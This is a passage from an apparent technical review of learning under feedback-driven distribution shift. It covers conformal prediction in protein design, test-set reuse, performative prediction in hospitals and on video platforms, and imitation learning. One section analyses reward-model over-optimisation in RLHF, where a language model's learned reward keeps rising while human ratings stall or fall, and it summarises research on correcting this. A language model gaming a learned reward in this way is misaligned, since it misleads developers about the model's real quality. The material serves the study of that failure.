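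The confidence set contains every candidate value for which the new protein's error is at most the weighted 90th percentile. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that such sets contain the true value at least 90% of the time, for any model and any number of training records. The proof requires overlap for every target that the data could produce, and the method requires the density ratios. Protein engineers often know these ratios because they chose both how to generate the training proteins and the rule for proposing new ones.

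A direct calculation requires retraining the model for every combination of a left-out record and a candidate value. With 384 records and 111 candidate values, that is 42,735 models. For ridge regression (a form of linear regression that keeps coefficients small) and Gaussian process regression, a shortcut reduces the number to 385.

When data are plentiful, the engineer can instead split them, training the model on some records and holding the rest back. Fixing the model also fixes the target distribution, and the held-back records are independent of both, so the problem is ordinary covariate shift again. The independence lasts only until she uses the held-back records to choose something else.

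The 90% coverage is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, from drawing the training data to testing a protein, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular protein. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore consider these sets more useful for choosing a design algorithm than for judging individual designs.

### Results on proteins

To check coverage, one needs the true value of every protein that the algorithm might propose. Fannjiang and colleagues used measurements of all 8,192 variants that combine two fluorescent proteins differing at 13 positions. They trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 randomly chosen variants, then sampled a new one with probability proportional to

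exp(λ × predicted brightness)

A higher λ favours high predictions more strongly, and λ = 0 gives the training distribution. The experiments used 2,000 trials for each combination of sample size and λ, with a coverage target of 90%.

For blue fluorescence, coverage never rose far above the target, peaking at 92.4% with 96 training records and λ = 6, so the sets were not much wider than necessary. But with 96 records and λ = 4, or with 96 or 192 records and λ = 6, many sets were too wide to be informative because they covered the whole range of brightness in the data.

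For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising with λ. But as λ rose above 2, the sets became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of one of the original proteins. An engineer who looked only at the predictions would have seen no reason to stop increasing λ.

Fannjiang and colleagues also tried the weights for ordinary covariate shift, which treat the target as fixed in advance. These weights don't guarantee coverage under feedback. In these experiments the resulting sets tended to be too wide and did not undercover, but they could be too narrow elsewhere. The two methods gave similar sets when replacing a single training record had little effect on the target, as with more records, stronger regularisation or a lower λ.

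A second experiment used data splitting on about 8.6 million variants of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with how well each variant packaged its genetic material as the outcome. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on all but a million of the variants, and in each of 500 trials used 10,000 of the held-back records to construct the prediction sets. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no sets were infinite for λ up to 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the designed proteins received an infinite set, which rules out no value. This happens when the designed protein has more than about a tenth of the total weight, which leaves too little weight on the held-back records to limit the set. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) later used the same data to predict the full distribution of each outcome,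 and again obtained well-calibrated results with weights that account for the design rule.

Each of these experiments involves a single round of design. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to many rounds, in which each new input may depend on all earlier data while P(Y|X) stays fixed. It proves that valid confidence sets exist for any joint distribution with a density. The general method requires knowing that density and evaluating it for every ordering of the records, and 20 records have about 2.4 quintillion orderings. The paper also derives practical versions for cases where the algorithm causes the shift, so the weights are known. In simulated protein design and active learning, where an algorithm chooses which outcomes to measure next, these versions kept their coverage when existing methods did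 not.

A guarantee can therefore hold even when test data depend on training data over many rounds, but its calculation must account for that dependence.

### Bounds that hold for every choice at once

Some older guarantees need no correction. For example, the inequality of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues holds no matter how the target and predictor were chosen.

Bounds on the source error also remain valid if they cover the whole hypothesis class at once. With 10,000 test records and 95% confidence, the measured error of one model fixed in advance is within 1.4 percentage points of its true source error. For 1,000 models at once, the margin is 2.3 points. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) notes that when a sample is large enough to cover a whole class, it does not matter whether the analyst chooses from it adaptively.

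The same approach can make weighted estimates safe if the engineer lists the possible targets before seeing any data. In the example with 100 designs, the measurement of a design fixed in advance exceeds its true value by more than 1.64 only 5% of the time. To cover all 100 designs at once, the margin must be 3.28, which is larger than the winner's average overestimate of 2.5.

### Reusing test data

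A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's error only if the model does not depend on the test data. Suppose emergency admissions were as unpredictable as coin flips, so no rule could be right more than half the time. An analyst writes 101 rules that guess at random and tests each on the same 1,000 records. She reverses the predictions of every rule that scores below 50%, then combines all 101 rules by majority vote. The vote will be right for about 60% of the test records but only 50% of new patients.

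If she had reported the best of the 101 original rules, its score would have been about 54%. A standard bound for 101 rules fixed in advance allows for a chance deviation of 6 points, which covers the best rule but not the vote. The vote is not one of those 101 rules, because she built it from their test results.

Dwork and colleagues show how to account for this by counting the results an analyst might have seen. She learned from each test only whether a rule scored above or below 50%, so there are 2^101 possible sets of answers, each leading to a different vote. A bound that holds for all of these votes allows a deviation of 19 points, which does cover the 10-point gap. In general, an analyst can overfit less to a test set when she learns fewer bits of information from it.

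They also propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits what the analyst learns about the test data. For each model she submits, it compares the average scores on the training and test data. If the two are close, it returns only the training average. Otherwise, it returns the test average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise is based on differential privacy, a technique that prevents the output from depending much on any single record.

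With a large enough test set, all the answers are accurate with high probability until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of test records, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of the number of records. But the constants in the theorem are very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, answers accurate to within 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 17 million test records. A standard bound would require about 530 if the analyst fixed all 1,000 questions in advance. Thresholdout may well work with far fewer records than 17 million, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

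Thresholdout also assumes that every question is about the population the test set was drawn from. It prevents a hospital from overfitting to last year's records, but those records may include few of the patients the next decision depends on.

### Language models optimised against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models, combines several of these problems. First, a language model writes pairs of responses to prompts, and people choose the response they prefer from each pair. Developers then fit a reward model that predicts these choices by scoring each response. Finally, they train the language model to write responses with high scores. The language model is the policy here, and each response is an action.

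As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising, but at some point human ratings of the responses stop improving or even fall. This over-optimisation can occur even if people's preferences stay the same. If X is a prompt with two responses and Y is the preferred one, P(Y|X) can remain fixed while the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on responses that the model greatly overrates. It compares this with adaptive data analysis.

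*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses over-optimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. If no reward model in the class matches human preferences exactly, the best model for the initial policy's responses is generally not the best for responses from a later policy. Even unlimited preference data from the initial policy would not fix this mismatch.

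Their remedy is to refit the reward model to the original preference data with importance weights. The weight for a pair of responses, a and b, to a prompt s is

π_new(a|s) π_new(b|s) / (π_old(a|s) π_old(b|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy gives response a. Language models calculate these probabilities, so nobody has to estimate the density ratio. Overlap also holds formally, because a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. That probability may be so small that no such response ever appears in the data.

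Ackermann and colleagues alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model, without new human labels. They first tested this on an artificial problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small neural network as the reward model. Standard training stopped improving early, while the corrected version came close to the best policy after three rounds. They then trained language models to summarise posts and to answer questions. A larger reward model, instead of people, labelled the training data and judged how often the trained model's response beat a reference response.

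| Language model and task | Win rate, standard RLHF | Win rate, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected version did better in every case, though only the first row averages several training runs. How much of the gain came from the weights is less clear. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce their variance, which turns a density ratio of one million into 1.014. They also changed the RLHF penalty, which normally discourages a policy from moving away from the initial model, to use the previous round's policy as the reference instead. In a separate comparison with single runs, standard training had a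 win rate of 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so the penalty accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error also has no term for feedback. The later policy depends on the first reward model, which depends on the same preference data that the weights are meant to correct. The weights are fixed, but the target depends on the sample, as in the example with 100 designs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their correction does not ensure that training reaches the best policy.

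*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the reward model throughout training. The reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input, so that it can adjust as the policy changes. The method raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. But the preference pairs used for the updates consist of the responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. These pairs contain no new information about what people prefer, so the updates may not correct the reward model's scores for a type of response it has consistently overrated.

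Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage that a reward model's errors can do. Let e be the difference between the learned reward and the true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of e under the new policy equals its weighted average over the reward model's training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most

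C × √(average of e² on the training data)

where the coverage coefficient C is the square root of the average squared density ratio. If the reward model is wrong by 1 on 1% of its training distribution and the policy produces only those responses, C is 10 and the other factor is 0.1, so the bound is 1. This agrees with the earlier example and is again exact.

The coefficient C grows as the policy moves away from the training data. It is 90, for example, for two normal distributions with the same spread and means three standard deviations apart. Long responses can also increase C, because the density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios for its successive tokens (words or parts of words). If the token ratios were independent and each had an average square of 1.01, C would be 12 for a response of 500 tokens.

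This part of the bound holds for any policy, including one trained on the reward model. Tang and colleagues add a sampling term, for estimating the policy's performance from a limited number of prompts and responses, and a term for an approximation in the penalty that keeps the policy close to the initial model. Choosing the policy after seeing the evaluation data increases only the sampling term. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, choosing the best of 100 saved versions of the policy raises the part of the margin due to sampling prompts from about 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, ignoring a factor for the penalty. Adaptive choice therefore loosens the bound fairly little here, whereas a large C can make the bound useless however many prompts the developers use.

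Developers cannot simply calculate the bound, because they cannot directly observe the reward model's true average squared error in preference data. The bound still suggests that they can reduce the damage by making the reward model more accurate on its training distribution and by collecting new preferences on responses closer to those of the current policy. New preferences lower C only for policies near the one that produced the responses, so developers may need to collect more as training continues.

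## Populations that respond to each deployed model

Predictions about people can change their outcomes, because those people, or those who treat, teach or lend to them, may act on the prediction. Searching for a bright protein, by contrast, does not change how bright any protein is. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the term "performative" for predictions that change outcomes in this way. Their framework replaces the single target distribution with a family of distributions, one for each model that somebody might deploy.

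### The distribution map

The distribution map D assigns to each model h the distribution D(h) of inputs and outcomes that appears after h is deployed. In causal terms, D(h) is the distribution under an intervention that sets the deployed model to h. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) may depend on h. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each dependence. A triage system may change which patients arrive, causing covariate shift if the relation between symptoms and illness stays the same. A model that predicts readmission may prompt doctors to prevent it, causing concept shift.

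The performative risk of a model is its expected error on the distribution that it produces:

PR(h) = E_D(h)[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

A model h is performatively optimal if no other model in the class has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model in the class has lower error on D(h), the data that follow h's deployment. A hospital that deploys a stable model and retrains it on the resulting data gets the same model back.

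In the heart failure example, 20% of the hospital's patients have heart failure, and 60% of them need emergency admission, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose the hospital now gives extra care to heart failure patients whenever its model predicts admission, and this care halves their admission rate to 30%. The hospital chooses between two rules, one that predicts admission for all heart failure patients and one that predicts it for nobody.

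| Deployed rule | Error of "heart failure" rule on the resulting data | Error of "nobody" rule on the resulting data | Patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.22 | 0.14 | 14% |
| Nobody | 0.16 | 0.20 | 20% |

Neither rule is stable. Once the hospital deploys one of them, the other fits the new data better, so a hospital that keeps retraining will switch between them forever. The "nobody" rule is performatively optimal because its error on the data its own deployment produces is 0.20, compared with 0.22 for the other rule. But it also leads to six more admissions per 100 patients, which performative optimality leaves out because it concerns only prediction error.

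Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to verify than optimality. The hospital can check whether a model is stable from the data that follow its deployment, but checking whether it is optimal would require knowing what data would follow the deployment of every other model. They also note that the basic framework has no memory, so the population responds to each model as though it were the first. This is a strong assumption for patients who had a year of extra care under the previous model.

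### The transfer bound for an induced population

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, ask whether a model that is accurate on one population stays accurate after the population responds to it. Their first result is the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues with D(h) as the target:

ε_D(h)(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, D(h)) + λ

The earlier derivation still works when the target depends on the predictor, so at least one central theorem of domain adaptation theory applies to every deployment. This weakens the claim that the theory does not apply when models change their populations.

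The difficulty is that both the divergence and λ now depend on h, and the hospital cannot measure either before it deploys h.

Suppose the hospital has never used a model and is about to deploy the "heart failure" rule. The rule's source error is 0.16. Extra care does not change who has heart failure, so the divergence is 0, and the bound depends on how well the care works:

| Effect of extra care | λ | Bound on error after deployment | True error after deployment |
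|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Halves admissions | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Prevents all admissions | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The bound holds in all three cases, but the hospital cannot know which one it is in until it has tried the care. The bound is also lowest in the case where the true error is highest, so it would be a poor way to judge which deployments are risky.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally unclear how to compute their bounds, but suggest two ways to use them. A decision-maker can assume a model of how people respond and simulate D(h), or take the worst case among several plausible response models. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies responses that change P(Y|X) in proportion to the classifier's output. A learner that knows the response can then calculate an unbiased estimate of the performative risk from the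 original training data. Both approaches use an assumption about people's behaviour in place of unavailable data.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on error. If deployment changes the share of positive outcomes more than the share of positive predictions, the model must make mistakes either before or after deployment. In the heart failure example, admissions fall from 20% to 14% while the rule still predicts admission for 20% of patients. The two changes differ by 6 percentage points, so at least one of the two errors must be at least half that, or 3%. The actual errors, 16% and 22%, are much higher. Calculating this limit also requires knowing the population after deployment.

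Sometimes the response preserves P(Y|X). Chen and colleagues describe a loan applicant who sees that a lender's model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, and so uses $20,000 of savings to pay off debt. If the applicant's true creditworthiness changes along with the record, the covariate shift assumption can hold. The density ratios then depend on the model, and the cost of using the best source model instead of the performatively optimal one is at most

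√ε_S(h*) × (the sum of the standard deviations of the two models' density ratios)

where h* is the performatively optimal model. If h* has a source error of 0.04 and each standard deviation is 0.5, the cost is at most 0.2. In simulations based on credit scores and artificial data, the true cost stayed below the bound, though the bound was fairly loose under covariate shift.

### Why repeated retraining can converge

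The most common response to a change in the data is to retrain. Let G(h) be the model with the lowest error on D(h), so that retraining replaces h with G(h). Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to a stable model under three conditions:

- The population has limited sensitivity. If the parameters of two models are a distance t apart, the distributions they produce are at most kt apart in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one distribution into the other.
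- The loss is smooth. Moving a record by a distance t changes the slope of its loss, as a function of the model's parameters, by at most Lt.
- The loss is strongly convex. The slope rises by at least γt when the parameters move by t, so the loss is shaped like a bowl with a minimum amount of curvature.

The argument is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter. Take two models, h and h′, a distance t apart.

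1. By sensitivity, D(h) and D(h′) are at most kt apart.
2. By smoothness, the slopes of the average loss under the two distributions differ by at most Lkt at any given model.
3. G(h) minimises the average loss under D(h), so the slope there is zero. Under D(h′), the slope at G(h) is therefore at most Lkt in size.
4. By strong convexity, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The minimum under D(h′), which is G(h′), is therefore at most (kL/γ)t away from G(h).

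Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most kL/γ. If k < γ/L, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most this factor. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

The conditions place no separate restriction on P(Y|X), which may change at every step provided that a small change in the model never causes a large change in the data.

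Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex, or if the sensitivity reaches γ/L. They also extend their convergence result to finite samples, but the number of records needed in each round grows very quickly with the number of variables. With ten variables, halving the permitted distance from the stable model takes about a thousand times as many records.

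Limited sensitivity is hard to satisfy because many institutions act on cut-offs. If the hospital gives extra care to patients with a predicted probability of at least 50%, moving a prediction from 49% to 50% changes whether a patient gets that care. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools, which direct help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Graduation rates jump at the cut-off, with students just below it more likely to graduate than those just above.

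If patients receive extra care only when their predicted risk is above a cut-off, there may be no stable model. For example, a model trained before any extra care predicts that heart failure patients have a 60% chance of admission. They then receive the care, and only 30% need admission. The retrained model predicts 30%, so the care stops and the admission rate returns to 60%.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by allowing a mixture of models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, produces a stable mixture. The result requires no limit on how the population responds. Common methods such as gradient descent are no-regret when the loss is convex.

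In the heart failure example with squared loss, one such mixture predicts just over 50% in a third of the rounds and just under 50% in the rest. The average admission rate is then 50%, so no fixed prediction would do noticeably better. But heart failure patients receive extra care in only a third of the rounds, although always receiving it would reduce their admission rate to 30%. The mixture is stable only because the hospital keeps changing how it treats them.

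### Stable models need not be optimal

Even when retraining converges, it may not find the model with the lowest performative risk. A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, restated here for an emergency department, shows why. Half of the department's patients look sicker than the other half. Without a score, doctors would admit 65% of the sicker-looking half and 35% of the others. The department then introduces a score for each group. For every percentage point the score is above or below 50%, the group's admission rate rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

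Retraining gives the sicker group scores of 65%, 68.75% and then 69.7%, approaching 70%. At 70% for the sicker group and 30% for the others, the scores match the actual admission rates, so the model is stable. Its mean squared error is 0.210. Scores of 80% and 20% lead to actual rates of 72.5% and 27.5%, so they exaggerate the difference between the groups, but their error is only 0.205. The error is lower because the exaggeration makes doctors' decisions more predictable, which outweighs the loss of calibration.

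*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies the side effects of minimising performative risk over repeated deployments. A learner that does this makes different predictions from one that ignores feedback, which changes how the data evolve, and the effects compound over time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between stable and optimal models when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast as the data change. The bound is proportional to k/γ, so it is small when the population barely responds, but it may be too large to be useful when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model in the class.

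A stable model can also be accurate and still cause great harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Its model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0% for such patients. Further retraining will keep confirming this prediction, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

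### Strong feedback and a stable signal

Perdomo and colleagues' condition limits how strongly people may respond. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the response is strong but part of the outcome does not depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. When the platform deploys h, the average outcome for inputs X is

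E[Y|X] = α f*(X) + β h(X)

where f* is the stable signal, such as the quality of the video, α is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback.

Retraining with squared loss sets each new prediction to the average outcome under the old one. Hardt also allows a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which divides the new prediction by 1 + δ:

h_new = (α f* + β h_old) / (1 + δ)

For a video with f* = 1 and with α = 1, the predictions develop as follows from a start at 0:

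| Round | β = 0.5, no penalty | β = 1.5, no penalty | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.156 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), which is 0.5, 1.5 and 0.75 in the three cases. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge no matter how strong the positive feedback is.

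In all three cases P(Y|X) changes every round, which violates the covariate shift assumption. With β = 0.5, people watch the same video for an average of 1 minute, then 1.5, then 1.75, but the predictions converge and are correct on average in the limit. Interventions can therefore change P(Y|X) without ruling out every guarantee for a learner.

Deployment may also change P(X) in any way that preserves overlap, for example by attracting more viewers to some videos than others. This does not change the result, because Hardt's learner can choose any function of the inputs and has unlimited data. A correctly specified model needs no importance weights under covariate shift for the same reason.

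Predictions converge to 2 minutes in both cases, but they are accurate only with β = 0.5, when people watch for 2 minutes. With β = 1.5 and the penalty, people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. Retraining never corrects this error because the penalty always halves the prediction. The model still ranks the videos correctly, since every prediction is the same multiple of the stable signal.

The ranking can fail if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. Suppose one video has a stable signal of 1.2 and β = 0.5, while another has a stable signal of 1 and β = 1.5. With δ = 1, the predictions converge to 0.8 for the better video and 2 for the worse one. The worse video also has the longer watch time, 4 minutes compared with 1.6, so the platform's data will seem to confirm its ranking.

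Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure constant feedback. In the middle column of the table, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 1.5, so β is the ratio of these changes, 1.5. The platform can then calculate the stable signal and the stable prediction without waiting for convergence. In this column, the stable prediction without a penalty is −2, but watch time can't be negative. The method also fails if the signal or the feedback changes over time, because the ratio then depends on those changes as well as on β.

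Convergence does not mean that the outcomes are good. In the first column, one of the eventual 2 minutes comes from the platform's own promotion of the video, and the result would be the same if that extra minute made viewers worse off.

### When the outside world changes too

A platform's audience or a hospital's patients will also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines the two sources of change. In each round, a share r of the data comes from an outside distribution that does not respond to the model, and the rest comes from the distribution map. Both r and the outside distribution may vary from round to round.

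The outside data weaken the feedback, changing the factor kL/γ in the derivation above to (1 − r)kL/γ, so retraining can converge with a more sensitive population. In Hardt's example with β = 1.5 and no penalty, suppose half the views come from links on other sites, where the platform's predictions have no effect and people watch for 1 minute on average. The overall average is then 1 + 0.75h, and the predictions converge to 4 instead of growing without limit.

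*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, reports a similar result for generative models that train partly on their own output. Retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

The disadvantage is that the stable model changes whenever the outside distribution changes. If viewers from other sites watch for a minute longer in each successive round, the stable prediction rises by 2 minutes per round. Because retraining uses the previous round's data, the deployed prediction always lags behind, and it ends up 8 minutes below the stable prediction and 2 minutes below what people actually watch.

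Lee and Zrnic prove a general bound of this kind. The total extra error from retraining, compared with deploying the stable model in every round, is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance that the stable model moves. This extra error stays limited if the outside distribution settles, but may grow with every round if the distribution keeps jumping.

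Lee and Zrnic tested this on credit records from 30,000 people, with simulated responses. When the outside distribution was fixed, retraining worked best if that distribution had a large share. When it changed at random, retraining worked better if its share shrank quickly. Whether an outside influence helps or harms therefore depends mainly on how much it changes. Lee and Zrnic do not know whether their bounds are the best possible, and they describe their assumptions about the loss and the population's sensitivity as fairly restrictive.

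### Learning from a sample that has already responded

Most of these results treat the full distribution D(h) as known, or assume fresh samples from it in every round. A hospital or job centre may instead test a model on a few people before using it on everyone, and both groups may respond. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds for this situation in *Performative Learning Theory*. In the worst case, the people in the test act in ways that make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the model's accuracy in the test overstates its accuracy in the wider population.

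Their bounds include a term that grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model. The term can also grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds if the responses are strong enough. A larger sample does not reduce this term if the same share of people responds.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the calculation with German employment records. Job centres often give training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, which may help them find work. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, at least one recorded feature changed within 14 days for 1,816 of them. After one round of retraining, the bound on how far the model's logistic loss in the population could exceed its loss in the sample was about 0.30. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this, and the population's possible response to the model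 accounted for 0.29. For comparison, predicting 50% for everybody gives a logistic loss of 0.69.

The example is illustrative because the records do not include the predictions that job centres used. It still suggests that feedback can dominate a guarantee even when only 3% of people respond. Rodemann and colleagues find that the model trained before anyone responded has the tightest bound. Later samples still help estimate how strongly people respond, which can tighten that model's bound.

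### Evidence from hospitals

In the largest test of retraining in medicine, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated what would happen if doctors acted on a model's predictions. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and varied how often the doctors followed the model and how well their treatment worked.

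Sensitivity was held at 90%, so a model for predicting death always identified 90% of the patients who died. Specificity was then measured as the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raised no alarm.

- After one retraining on data that the model had influenced, specificity fell by 9% to 39%.
- When the hospital created its mortality model after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use, specificity fell by 8% to 15%.
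- When both models were in use at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The first result likely occurs because patients whom doctors save in response to an alarm are recorded as survivors, although their inputs resemble those of patients who die. This makes survivors harder to distinguish from patients who die, so a model that must still identify 90% of deaths raises more false alarms. The second result extends the problem to models that a hospital has never deployed. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* (2023) explains that preventing a complication such as sepsis may also prevent a resulting death, which changes the data for any later mortality model.

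The convergence theorems concern where retraining leads, not whether accuracy rises along the way, so these falls do not contradict them. The falls also do not show that patients did worse because, as Balcarcel and colleagues point out, a model whose alarms prompt the most effective treatment may appear the least accurate afterwards. Vaid and colleagues conclude that no single way of updating models seems to preserve performance in every case, and that hospitals may need to record when a model has influenced care. Their results depend on assumed rates of adherence and treatment success, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

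A later study, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect for CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers followed up 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with whether they took further action.

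Colacci and colleagues used these observations to choose realistic values for a simulation of retraining. The setting closest to CHARTwatch assumed that an alert saved the patient in about 10% of cases. They concluded that any single retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up over time. They used data on real alerts and clinicians' reactions but only simulated the retraining, so the study does not show what happens when a hospital repeatedly retrains a model in use.

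Such evidence is scarce, partly because hospitals may not plan for it. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that many models in clinical use lack an updating strategy. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, like van Amsterdam and colleagues, recommends causal evaluation, ideally with randomisation, because a model's alerts become part of the treatment.

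Colacci and colleagues also tested removing patients from the new training data if they had an alert but did not deteriorate, which seemed to reduce the damage from retraining. Some of these patients may have stayed well because of the alert, but the hospital cannot distinguish them from patients who were never in danger. If both groups are removed, the only alerted patients left are those who deteriorated, so a model trained on the remaining data could overestimate the risk for similar patients.

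## Errors that accumulate when a policy produces its own inputs

The argument's remaining premise is that the theory covers a single transfer, whereas errors in a sequence can accumulate. Imitation learning, in which a learner tries to copy an expert, allows a separate test of this premise. Here X is the learner's current state and Y is the action the expert would take in that state. The right action in each state never changes, so P(Y|X) is stable, but the learner's actions help determine which states come next.

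Suppose a doctor adjusts each patient's insulin dose every morning for 100 days, and a hospital trains a policy on her records. She doses well, so her patients' blood sugar rarely strays far from normal, and the records contain few examples of how she would treat a very high reading. If the policy gives a wrong dose one morning, the next reading may be one of these rare high ones, where the policy is more likely to give another wrong dose.

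### From ε to εT²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can make the cost of imitation grow with the square of the horizon T. Let each day cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if blood sugar leaves the safe range and 0 if it doesn't. Let ε be the probability that the policy's dose differs from the doctor's, averaged over the T days of the doctor's own cases. For simplicity, assume that the doctor always gives the same dose in the same state. The bound then takes four steps:

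1. Let ε_t be the policy's error rate on day t, in the states that the doctor's patients reach. These rates add up to Tε.
2. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the doctor would have done, so its patient is in a state that hers would reach. The probability that the first mistake comes on day t is therefore at most ε_t.
3. After that, the patient may be in states that the records do not cover. In the worst case, every remaining day costs 1, which adds at most T to the total.
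4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε_1 + … + ε_T) = εT².

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 bad days. If the doses had no effect on later states, the expected number of wrong doses would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The quadratic growth is real, not just the result of a loose proof. If the policy has the same chance of a first mistake every day and the patient never recovers from one, the expected number of bad days is 4.9 over 100 days and 18.8 over 200, almost four times as many. The expected number over 100 days reaches the full 10 if all the mistakes fall on the first day, when the policy has a 10% chance of a wrong dose that ruins all 100 days. Ross and colleagues describe a similar example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program is trained with the correct previous item as input, but in use it receives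 its own previous prediction. With the same ε and T, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average.

One-shot theory gives nearly the same answer. If the policy's error rate on the doctor's states is ε every day, the probability that it has made a mistake before day t is at most (t − 1)ε. The total variation distance between its states and the doctor's on day t is therefore also at most (t − 1)ε. Since the right dose in each state is fixed, the policy's error rate on day t is at most ε plus this distance, or tε. Adding these bounds over 100 days gives at most 5.05 expected wrong doses.

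The third premise is therefore false if it means that a transfer bound cannot cover a sequence, because each day's bound is valid and so is their sum. But the distance between source and target can grow every day, so the sum may become too large to be useful.

### How DAgger obtains linear growth

The derivation assumes the worst about states that the expert never reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing information by asking the expert about the states that the learner reaches:

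1. Record the expert at work and train a policy on the results.
2. Run this policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action she would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
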